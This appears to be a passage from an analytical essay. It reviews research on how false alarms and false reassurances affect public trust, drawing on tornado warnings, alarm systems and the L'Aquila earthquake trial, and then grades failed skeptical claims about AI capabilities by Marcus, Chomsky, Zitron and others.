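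The advantage also depended on comparison with a text that gave no warning. In the fourth study, participants read one text at a time and rated its usefulness out of 7. The texts with and without a warning scored about the same when people read them first, at 5.4 and 5.5. The text with the warning scored higher only when people had already read the one without it. There were weaker signs that readers marked down an author for not mentioning a danger the readers already knew about. Someone who warns of a danger might therefore gain most when appearing next to someone who doesn't mention it.

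People also seem somewhat readier to believe statements about hazards than statements about benefits. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, worded each of ten facts as both a hazard and a benefit. On a 7-point scale of how true the statements seemed, 202 people gave the hazard versions an average of 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. A second study with 977 people found almost the same gap. Fessler and colleagues propose that evolution favored believing warnings because wrongly ignoring one has usually harmed people more than wrongly heeding one. The same reasoning justifies a low threshold for giving warnings.

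Neither set of experiments tested how people judge a source after an error, because no participant learned that the danger wasn't real. Boyer and Parren speculate that warners who are wrong may keep their advantage because people rarely test claims of danger. This is plausible for claims about leeches, and more so for claims about a catastrophe with no predicted date. A statement about benefits is closer to a sales pitch than to a reassurance, so the second result applies better to comparing warnings with overclaims than with reassurances.

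Some evidence also points the other way. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) found in eleven experiments that people dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger obviously had no control over it. In one experiment, a research assistant drew a number to decide whether participants won $2, and a colleague read it out. Losers liked the colleague less than winners did. Warren (2019) notes in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* that people in one of the studies also judged the messenger less competent.

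The two findings are probably consistent, because nothing can be done about a lost draw, while a person who hears about leeches can wear thicker socks. A warning that the listener can't act on may be closer to plain bad news. People also disliked the messengers less after learning that they meant well. People who warn of AI catastrophe could therefore lose goodwill before any forecast fails if listeners suspect their motives.

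Outlandish claims may make people look less competent. In *The motivations and reputational consequences of spreading conspiracy theories*, Cao, van Prooijen and van Vugt found over five studies that people who spread conspiracy theories generally seemed more dominant but less warm and less competent. The damage to their reputation was smaller during conflict between groups. An audience that finds talk of human extinction absurd may therefore think less of the speaker from the start, though this effect might be weaker among people who already feel threatened.

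### News that fits what people already think

Eiser and White describe a rival view to the idea that bad news always counts for more, in which people believe whatever agrees with their existing attitudes. Earlier work on a food coloring, which came close to directly comparing warnings with reassurances, had found that people trusted messages calling it harmful more than messages calling it safe. But when White and other colleagues studied this again, bad news about food colorings had the larger effect only on people who already disliked them. For vitamins, which people mostly like, good news tended to have the larger effect.

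White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, tried the same thing with whole industries. They gave participants six good and six bad events set in either nuclear power or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news moved trust more than good news did for nuclear power, but the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals.

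Attitudes can persist even after a disaster. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well.

This process applies to both false alarms and false reassurances. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will readily take a skeptic's false reassurance as proof that skeptics are unreliable, but may treat a false alarm as bad timing. Someone who thinks the danger is hype will do the reverse. Politics may influence which view people start with. Fessler and colleagues (2017) found in two online studies of Americans that more conservative people had a stronger tendency to believe claims about hazards over claims about benefits, although neither study was about AI.

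In their study of nuclear managers, White and Eiser also found that a single bad event changed trust more than a single good one. The bad event lowered trust by 1.55 points, while the good event raised it by only 0.83. General policies had nearly equal effects, with a good policy raising trust by 1.69 points and a bad one lowering it by 1.68. People seem to accept one clear failure as evidence about a manager's character, but want broader evidence before they give credit.

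### The L'Aquila earthquake

The penalty for a false reassurance can go well beyond lost trust. On March 31, 2009, after small tremors near the Italian town of L'Aquila, a panel of experts met to assess the risk. According to Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake without saying one was certain. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, gave the public a much more soothing message. DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* reports the message as "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving the pressure. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some of the dead said the reassurance had persuaded people to stay in their homes.

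In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than prosecutors had asked for. Many scientists were outraged because they believed the seven were being punished for failing to predict an earthquake. The judge, Marco Billi, denied that this was the charge and faulted the experts for not properly analyzing the threat. In a 943-page explanation that Physics World describes, he said they had knowingly taken part in a "media operation".

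Three appeal judges overturned most of that verdict in November 2014, clearing the six scientists and cutting De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that they acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. Italy's highest court confirmed the scientists' acquittals on November 20, 2015. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

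So only the official whose message had calmed the public remained convicted. The case resembles the concealed miss in the nuclear experiment because the public heard a confident reassurance but not the doubts experts had raised in their meeting. Still, we can't infer much from it about how far public trust in earthquake scientists fell, because courts punish harm and breaches of duty, while a loss of credibility should depend on what the error reveals about the speaker's judgment. But even the six who were cleared went through about five years of investigations, trials and appeals, according to Physics Today, and an expert who saw that would have good reason to avoid saying "no danger".

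### From plant managers to AI commentators

Most people who argue about AI in public are in a different position from a plant manager or De Bernardinis. A manager decides whether to shut down a reactor, has a duty to protect the people nearby, and loses money if the shutdown was unnecessary. That loss makes a false alarm good evidence that the manager puts safety first. A commentator who warns of an AI catastrophe doesn't have to shut anything down and may even gain readers. The False Alarm Effect is therefore likely to be weaker for commentators and might vanish. It probably applies best to AI company executives, who can delay a product over a danger that later proves imaginary.

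Commentators probably also face milder penalties for false reassurance than managers do. A columnist who had told people in L'Aquila not to worry would probably never have been charged with manslaughter. The misses in these experiments were also failures to respond to a danger, and harm usually followed. But when a capability skeptic says that AI can't win a gold medal in mathematics and it then does, nobody is hurt, and the audience may feel only that the skeptic was wrong about mathematics. The experiments apply better to risk skeptics, but only if AI does serious damage that they had told people not to expect.

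Concealment also works differently for commentators. Managers who hide a leak prevent residents from protecting themselves. A commentator's failed forecast is already public, so the closest equivalent is to ignore it or insist that it meant something else. That might annoy an audience, but it is unlikely to do as much damage as a cover-up at a nuclear plant. Admitting the error probably still helps somewhat, since openness raised trust in several kinds of manager after several kinds of outcome.

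The effect of existing attitudes probably carries over to AI best, and may well be stronger there. Participants in the nuclear experiment read that the alarm came from a faulty warning system, so it was clearly false. Claims about AI are seldom settled so clearly, and the less clear the outcome, the easier it is for people to decide that their own side was right.

One speaker's error may also reduce trust in others. In a follow-up experiment, Eiser and White found that when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people lost some trust in doctors in general, though less than they lost in that doctor. Careful AI skeptics could likewise lose credibility when someone else's claim of a "0% chance" proves wrong, as could careful warners when someone else's predicted doomsday date passes without incident.

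## How trust changes when errors repeat

A plant manager who admits to one false alarm may gain trust, but people who hear many false alarms may stop acting on warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the main studies of weather forecasts and alarm systems have found this effect, though it is usually mild. Failures to warn also reduce trust. Which error reduces it more depends on how often each happens, how burdensome it is to respond, and whether people notice the error.

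### Salting the roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and either salted the roads for $1,000 or risked a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Most students also had a computer aid that recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the group. Salting was worth the money at any chance above 20%. Every group had 18 freezing nights.

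| Aid's threshold | False alarms | Misses | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

(The last column compares students' choices with those of students who had no aid. A score of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference on average.)

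The effect of false alarms is clearest between the first two groups. The 10% aid gave nine more false alarms than the 20% aid, and students who used it trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less. The share of its recommendations that proved false was only slightly higher, at 68% against 64%. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in decisions about weather. The effect in their experiment was moderate.

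The 40% aid gave ten fewer false alarms than the 30% aid but missed five more freezes, and students trusted the two about equally. This suggests that one miss reduced trust about as much as two false alarms, though the estimate is very rough because trust differed so little between the groups. If it is right, students didn't penalize misses in proportion to the harm. Following the advice cost them an extra $4,000 on a missed freeze, four times the $1,000 for a false alarm, but a miss reduced trust only about twice as much.

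Students' stated trust also didn't match their behavior. Those with the 40% aid gave the highest trust ratings, but its advice had no influence on them overall. They were right to resist it, because an aid that recommends salting only when the chance of freezing is at least 40% will often advise against salting when it is worthwhile. From the trust ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that fewer false alarms had made the advice more credible.

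Trust may also recover slowly. In an earlier version of the task, students who saw a run of accurate forecasts first rated their trust in them at 2.86 out of 5. Students who saw the same forecasts after a run of inaccurate ones rated their trust at 2.36.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a harder test because people have lived with them for years and the consequences are real. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and about three in ten tornadoes strike without warning.

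Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, the share of warnings that prove false. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected and injured 14% to 32% more. Simmons and Sutter also found that longer notice of a tornado had an effect on casualties of about the same size, and concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

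In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such harm from false tornado warnings in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, 87% of the tornado warnings in participants' counties over the previous five years had been false. Participants estimated 39% on average, and their estimates didn't correlate with their county's actual rate. The actual rate also didn't predict whether participants said they had taken protective action in a past tornado. 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess it.

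The two studies can disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while Lim and colleagues asked people what they had done or would do. Saying you will follow the next warning is easier than following it, and surveys exclude people who died because they ignored one. Lim and colleagues also found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had taken action. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings both act on them and notice when they are wrong.

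That can't be the whole explanation, because Lim and colleagues tested the official ratios too. But a typical county in their data had only about a dozen tornado warnings in five years, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false. Differences between counties may have been too small or too random for residents to notice. The casualty study also has a weakness, because areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons its controls missed.

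Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, come closest to reconciling the two. They telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. When a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that people took any protective action were about 18% lower. The number of false alarms people thought they had received made no clear difference to what they did. Most thought false alarms were rare, even though more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the study suggests that false alarms can change people's behavior even if they don't keep count of them.

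People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and some of them mentioned lying. These groups would presumably draw different conclusions about a forecaster from the same failed warning.

Few tornado studies consider missed events as well as false alarms. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed people across a large region about how accurate they thought their warnings were. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and with it people's stated willingness to respond to a future warning. Ripberger and colleagues also compared the answers with official records and found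 that perceived accuracy depended only partly on the actual record, and also on people's knowledge and demographic characteristics.

### Alarms and silence

Researchers who study alarm systems distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work when it is silent. The simplest theory is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

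In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while a system signaled problems in a second task. For half, the system's errors were mostly false alarms, and for the other half, mostly misses. Everyone used both a 90% reliable version and a 60% reliable one. Lower reliability affected compliance only among people whose system was prone to false alarms, and reliance only among those whose system was prone to misses.

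That fits the simple theory, but Chancey's analysis of trust complicates it. False alarms affected trust, and through it both compliance and reliance. Misses affected reliance, with no sign that trust was involved. People may respond to misses by checking more often, but repeated false alarms may convince them that the whole system is bad. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, summarizes an earlier experiment by Dixon and two colleagues that had a similar result. False alarms made people less willing to believe the system both when it sounded and when it stayed silent, while misses only made them doubt its silence.

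By the Bayesian benchmark, people are often wrong to rely less on a source after false alarms, because one with a low warning threshold rarely misses a danger.

Ugarov and colleagues found the same mistake in a laboratory experiment with 207 people. A black ball cost a participant $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. Before deciding whether to pay, participants got a hint about the ball's color from a cartoon gremlin picked at random from a group. Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said "black", and some always said "white". If a group contained only truth-tellers and gremlins that always said "black", a hint of "white" had to be true. But 28% of participants bought protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when every gremlin told the truth. On average, participants put the chance of a black ball at 21% when it was zero.

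When the group contained only truth-tellers and gremlins that always said "white", misses were possible but a hint of "black" was certain to be true. Participants still put the chance of a black ball at only 62% on average after such a hint, yet 86% bought protection. Their doubt had little practical effect because it was still worth paying $5 to avoid a 62% chance of losing $20. When precautions are cheap, people will probably act on a warning even if they distrust it a lot. Distrust more easily undermines a reassurance, because a small remaining doubt may be enough to make precautions worthwhile.

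There was no cry-wolf effect here. People bought protection after a hint of "black" about as often when false alarms were possible (81%) as when every gremlin was honest (83%). But they had only read about false alarms, not experienced them. Many seem to have treated an unreliable gremlin of either kind as a reason to buy protection, and about a third mentioned dishonest gremlins when explaining their choices.

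Ugarov and colleagues also asked participants how much they would pay for a hint before seeing it. Participants lowered their price by nearly the same amount for each extra percentage point of false alarms as for each extra point of misses, whatever the chance of a black ball. They should have lowered it three times as much for false alarms as for misses when that chance was 10%, and three times as much for misses as for false alarms when it was 50%. For the rarer losses, they overpaid by about $0.61 on average for hints that gave false alarms but never missed. So people choosing among sources of warnings about rare dangers may start out too tolerant of false alarms. Ugarov and colleagues expect this tolerance to change with experience, as it might after a year of living with a smoke alarm's false alarms.

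### Giving the odds

Stating a probability seems to limit the damage that errors do to trust in a source. In the salting experiment, about half of the students with an aid also saw the probability of freezing. They trusted the forecasts more than the other half did (2.74 against 2.49) and made better decisions. Adding the probability to the 20% aid also helped more than raising its threshold to 30%, which had no clear effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. This is evidence against withholding warnings to preserve credibility, at least where forecasters can give a probability instead. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* similarly reports two experiments in which people trusted tornado warnings with probabilities more than the usual outline on a map.

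Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, looked more closely at why this happens. In their main study, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Protection cost half of the students 75 tokens, so their sensible default was to take the risk. It cost the others 25 tokens, so theirs was to pay. Some students received a flat recommendation each round, some the probability of a loss, some both, and some neither.

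Probabilities worked much better than flat recommendations when the forecast called for departing from the default. Students whose default was to take the risk paid for protection in 88% of the cases where they should have if they saw a probability, and in 62% if they saw only a recommendation. Among students whose default was to pay, the corresponding figures for taking the risk were 94% and 68%. Flat recommendations worked somewhat better when the default was right.

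Past errors explain part of this difference. Each earlier forecast that had pointed the wrong way reduced the odds that students would follow the next advice to leave the default. The reduction was about 5% for students who saw probabilities and about 9% for those who saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok think errors hurt recommendations more because a recommendation without a probability conveys a certainty that the forecaster doesn't have. In a second study, they explained to students how they had derived the recommendation, but this did little to make up for the missing probability.

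Probabilities have a drawback for rare dangers, though. In the earlier version of the salting task, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature or a recommendation. A source that gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore stay credible but fail to persuade people to take precautions that a 10% chance would justify. In a third salting experiment, students made fewer mistakes when they saw both the probability and the recommendation.

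### When one error costs more than the other

False alarms can reduce trust more in total even if each miss does more damage than each false alarm. If three in four tornado warnings are false and three in ten tornadoes come without warning, there are seven false alarms for every miss. A miss would then have to reduce trust seven times as much as a false alarm for the totals to be equal, but in the salting experiment it reduced trust roughly twice as much. Where misses are about as common as false alarms, the same ratio would make misses the bigger problem.

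How people react to repeated false alarms also depends on how burdensome it is to respond. Zuniga and colleagues gave 60 students a simulated mining task with one of four alarms, all equally good at telling full carts from unfilled ones but with different thresholds. The most sensitive alarm caught 91% of full carts and sounded for 15% of the others, while the least sensitive caught 67% and sounded for 3%. With each alarm, students checked the cart about 97% of the time it sounded. Checking took a click and carried no direct penalty, so false alarms gave them little reason to stop. Ugarov and colleagues recount a case where responding was more disruptive. The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig was switched off before the 2010 blowout, which killed 11 workers, so that false alarms would not wake the crew at 3 a.m.

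Zuniga and colleagues also didn't tell students when the alarm had missed a full cart. Students whose alarms missed the most made no more checks of their own than the others did. People can only penalize errors they notice, and false alarms are often easier to notice because an alarm prompts people to check. A miss may go unnoticed until harm occurs, but if the harm is serious, everyone notices the miss.

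In Bolton and Katok's game, students who lost faith in the forecaster tended to go back to what they would have done without advice. The more past errors there were, counting false alarms and misses together, the less willing students were to leave that default, whether that meant ignoring a warning or a reassurance. The effect was somewhat stronger for warnings.

Repeated errors about AI probably favor reassurance, because most people carry on as they are by default. If experts on both sides keep making mistakes and the public stops listening to all of them, the result is much the same as if it had believed the risk skeptics. The cry-wolf effect should also be stronger for companies and governments than for ordinary readers, because acting on a warning might mean delaying a valuable product, whereas a reader can agree with the tenth warning as easily as the first. The default could be different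 for a regulator who must approve a system before its release. A record of errors would make that regulator slower to believe that a system is safe.

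## Which reassurances about AI failed, and how badly

The best-known flat claims since 2021 that AI couldn't do something have proved wrong, some within months. Skeptics' more careful statements have often held up, at least as worded, and forecasters who aren't skeptics also underestimated AI. Almost all of these errors were about what AI can do, and very few of the people who made them had said that AI was safe.

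### How to grade a claim

Grading a claim fairly takes seven facts: its exact words, its date, its deadline, its scope, how confident the speaker was, what happened, and how the speaker interprets the claim now.

The exact words matter because a headline can be much stronger than the text under it. The title of Marcus's 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, is unhedged. In the text, he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" (limits on improving models by adding data and computing power) and were "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns.

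A claim's date and deadline determine when it can fail. Marcus's essay, published on March 10, 2022, gave no deadline for its claims. According to *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 review by Luu, Zitron used to give dates but later wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" and gave fewer of them.

The scope of a reassurance can be the hardest fact to establish. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Such tasks could be very few or a great many. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reports how AI models did on four kinds of puzzle, and the results may or may not apply to reasoning in general.

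Audiences should penalize a failed reassurance much more heavily if it was stated as certain than if it was hedged. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), for example, wrote in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that a breakthrough in machine understanding "cannot" occur while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field.

The speaker's own reading comes last because speakers and their followers tend to grade generously. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite 86% accuracy for his predictions, but Luu puts the accuracy of the same predictions at 7%.

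The claims graded here are famous, some because they looked wrong, so the share that failed isn't a good estimate of how often skeptics are wrong in general.

### The verdicts

Several verdicts depend on what AI did in mathematics in 2026. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, recounts the main events. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

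*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

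*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a wide range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd has some stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, or AGI) had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. The numbers are still the best single guide to who expected what.

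| Claim | Who and when | Stated confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models are "stochastic parrots" | Bender and colleagues, March 2021 | High | Failed as a slogan; the original wording survives |
| Deep learning "may already be" near its scaling limits | Marcus, March 2022 | Low | Failed as a forecast of a stall; a narrower version survives |
| Programs like ChatGPT have "ineradicable defects" and cannot explain things | Chomsky and colleagues, March 2023 | Near certainty | Mostly failed where anyone can test it |
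| AI models are "sort of hitting the same ceiling" | The investor Marc Andreessen, November 2024 | Moderate | Failed as a guide to what came next |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini models is absurd | Zitron, 2025 | Near certainty | Failed badly; Gemini reached 750 million |
| Reasoning models have the "same fundamental limitations" as other models | Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025 | High | Some measurements stand; the conclusion failed |
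| Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI and mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Marcus, on a forecast of July 2025 | Near certainty | Failed badly |
| AI has a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 97.7% against | Failed, at a cost of 3.77 on the logarithmic score |
| AI will solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Median of AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by that date | About 28 years too late |

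### Marcus and the wall

Some of the most famous critics of Marcus's essay took it as a forecast that AI progress was about to stall, and read that way, it failed. He had written that larger models were starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. AI has since become much better at reasoning, at least in mathematics. Todd reports that AI scored 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

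In January 2020 Marcus also published a set of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong and called them a sign that it was time to consider other approaches. Two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them, as *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts, and Marcus produced a new list of 15. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes his reply to this kind of criticism, which was that a correct answer to any given example had become more likely but the underlying problem remained. That may be true, but if models can solve every example without that counting against his general claim, nobody can use the claim to predict what the next model will do.

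In early 2025, Marcus wrote in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that the essay was "bang on" in most respects. He granted that AI had made one more huge advance since 2022, and that he hadn't anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work.

Marcus defends his 2022 essay as a claim that pure scaling would not produce AGI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) reprinted two paragraphs that he called central to the essay. In one he wrote that the usual tests don't measure real comprehension, and in the other that scaling laws "might not hold forever". He left out the next sentence of the original, which was about already running into limits and so contained the timing. But when an interviewer for Communications of the ACM mentioned "diminishing returns", Marcus claimed the phrase, which comes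 from the omitted sentence, as his own from the 2022 essay.

The narrower claim, that scaling alone won't reach AGI, has held up so far. Marcus had said that new techniques would be necessary, and AI companies did add some, such as giving models time to reason before they answer. He had also wanted systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules, and Claude writing a proof that Lean checks is arguably an example. But most listeners wanted to know how fast AI would improve, and they could learn very little about that from a claim about scaling alone, because companies were also doing other things.

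The essay probably deserves a moderate penalty, because its text included hedges that its title left out.

Reports in late 2024 that AI progress had hit a wall had a similar problem. Andreessen's remark about a ceiling described the models of the day, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said only that some skepticism about scaling laws was good. In spring 2025, Marcus took a disappointing release from Meta as confirmation in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*. Todd thinks four sources of progress have all kept working: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, extra reasoning time, and software that lets models act as agents. Todd also says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. So people who reported a wall had some excuse at the time, but anyone who made plans assuming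 there was one was badly wrong.

Marcus repeated his scaling claim several times between 2022 and 2025. By the benchmark for repeated warnings, this counts as one error, not several.

### Chomsky, parrots and puzzles

Chomsky and colleagues were most confident about the claim that was hardest to test. Their one concrete example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which they thought a program "may well" take to mean that John won't talk to people. Anyone can give the sentence to a current chatbot and get the right reading. Chomsky and colleagues claimed more boldly that such programs lack the most critical capacity of any intelligence, the ability to say what is not the case and what could not be the case.

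This claim looked doubtful even in March 2023. A contributor to *Chomsky on ChatGPT*, an online discussion, objected that ChatGPT could already explain causes. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, Aaronson was astonished that even many AI experts who opposed language models refused to defend the essay. The claim looks much worse after the Erdős result, in which an OpenAI model clearly established that something was not so. It disproved mathematicians' belief, held for nearly 80 years, that the best solutions to Erdős's problem looked roughly like square grids.

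Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". Their "cannot" was more limited, since it applied only while programs like ChatGPT dominated the field. They could argue that a model with a proof checker is a different kind of program, though it was developed directly from the one they criticized. They may still be right that these systems don't reason as people do, but they were wrong to infer from this how little the systems could achieve.

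"Stochastic parrots" is a stranger case because the paper that made the phrase famous was a warning. Bender and colleagues asked whether researchers had thought enough about the risks of ever larger models, including environmental harm, biased training data and people mistaking generated text for meaningful speech. Readers who took the phrase to mean that the models were harmless did not get that idea from the paper.

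The original wording is also consistent with the Riemann proof. A Lean proof is a string of symbols that a computer accepts or rejects by following rules, so producing one is arguably a task "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". If so, manipulating form can achieve far more than most people who repeated the slogan thought. The claim is then still true, but it offers little of the reassurance it once seemed to.

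Shojaee and colleagues ran an experiment comparing pairs of models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One model in each pair was trained to write out long reasoning before answering. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning models delay the collapse but meet the "same fundamental limitations".

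A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), blamed the tests. One of the puzzles involves moving a stack of disks between pegs, and if it is the standard version, n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767, although the method is the same throughout. A model that knows the method can therefore fail because it runs out of room to write down the moves. Some of the other puzzles had no solution at all. The reply's conclusion was that the tests couldn't distinguish "reasoning from typing". (One of its two authors thanked Claude for doing most of the writing, and thanked readers for catching a mistake in an earlier draft.)

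The zero scores were real measurements, but the claim that they showed a "fundamental" limit didn't hold up. Seventeen months later, a reasoning model helped produce one of the longest proofs in history. The comparison isn't perfect, because Lean flags wrong steps and lets a model try again, while the models solving the puzzles had no such check. Still, a limit that disappears when a model can check its work applies only to using the model without that check.

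### Zitron's forecasts

Zitron's errors are the easiest to grade because he hedges so little. He called Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million.

Luu would put Zitron's stated confidence in some of his failed predictions at 99.9999% or more. One failure at that level carries a penalty of 13.8 on the logarithmic score, more than three times the superforecasters' penalty for the Olympiad. An insult doesn't translate directly into a probability, and Zitron might have given a lower number if asked. Even at 99%, the penalty would be 4.6.

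Luu's main example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta's annual revenue rose from $135 billion to $201 billion, Alphabet's from $307 billion to $403 billion, and Microsoft's from $228 billion to $305 billion. Strictly, this was a false alarm about the technology industry, not a false reassurance about AI. Zitron's statements about AI models are closer to reassurance. In January 2026 he said they were "basically the same as they were a year ago", six months after an AI system had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

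The review has limits. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, read the posts it linked to, and removed predictions that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true. One of these, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, was technically correct, since OpenAI did raise the money. Luu reasonably argues that such a prediction is almost uninformative, but a less hostile reader might have made different choices about what to remove. There was also only one scorer, who found the material exhausting and thought it "almost certain" that the review contained several errors. A reader had already caught one, about which OpenAI model Zitron had meant.

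The review is good evidence that Zitron made several extremely confident predictions that failed, but it isn't a reliable estimate of his overall accuracy. For that, we'd want a random sample of his claims and several independent scorers. Luu also thinks Zitron's reasoning is worse than his record of predictions. For example, Zitron's case against Meta relied on an outside estimate of Facebook's users that conflicted with most others.

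### "Pure fantasy" and the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus's worst miss was probably his dismissal of a forecast about AI's progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict that progress, in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem and hundreds of other open problems. It isn't entirely clear from so short a remark which part of the forecast Marcus was rejecting, but there is little doubt that he was confident.

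Todd gave a 7% chance of an AI solving a problem of that kind by December 2027 and calls the estimate "woefully off". His penalty under the logarithmic score is 2.66. If Marcus's "pure fantasy" means 1%, his penalty is 4.61. A listener who had trusted the two equally should have shifted to a weight of about 0.88 on Todd and 0.12 on Marcus for this question, assuming they were talking about roughly the same event.

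In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, but gave reasons not to read too much into it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months. They had also relied on Lean and on Mathlib's more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have anything like that. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive feat that didn't generalize to much else.

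He also pointed out that in 2024 he had predicted that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. This was a good call, and he made a similar argument about mathematics and coding in February 2025. But he predicted which field would benefit most, not how much it would benefit. The Schmidt remark suggests that he expected far less, and he doesn't mention that remark in his post on the proof.

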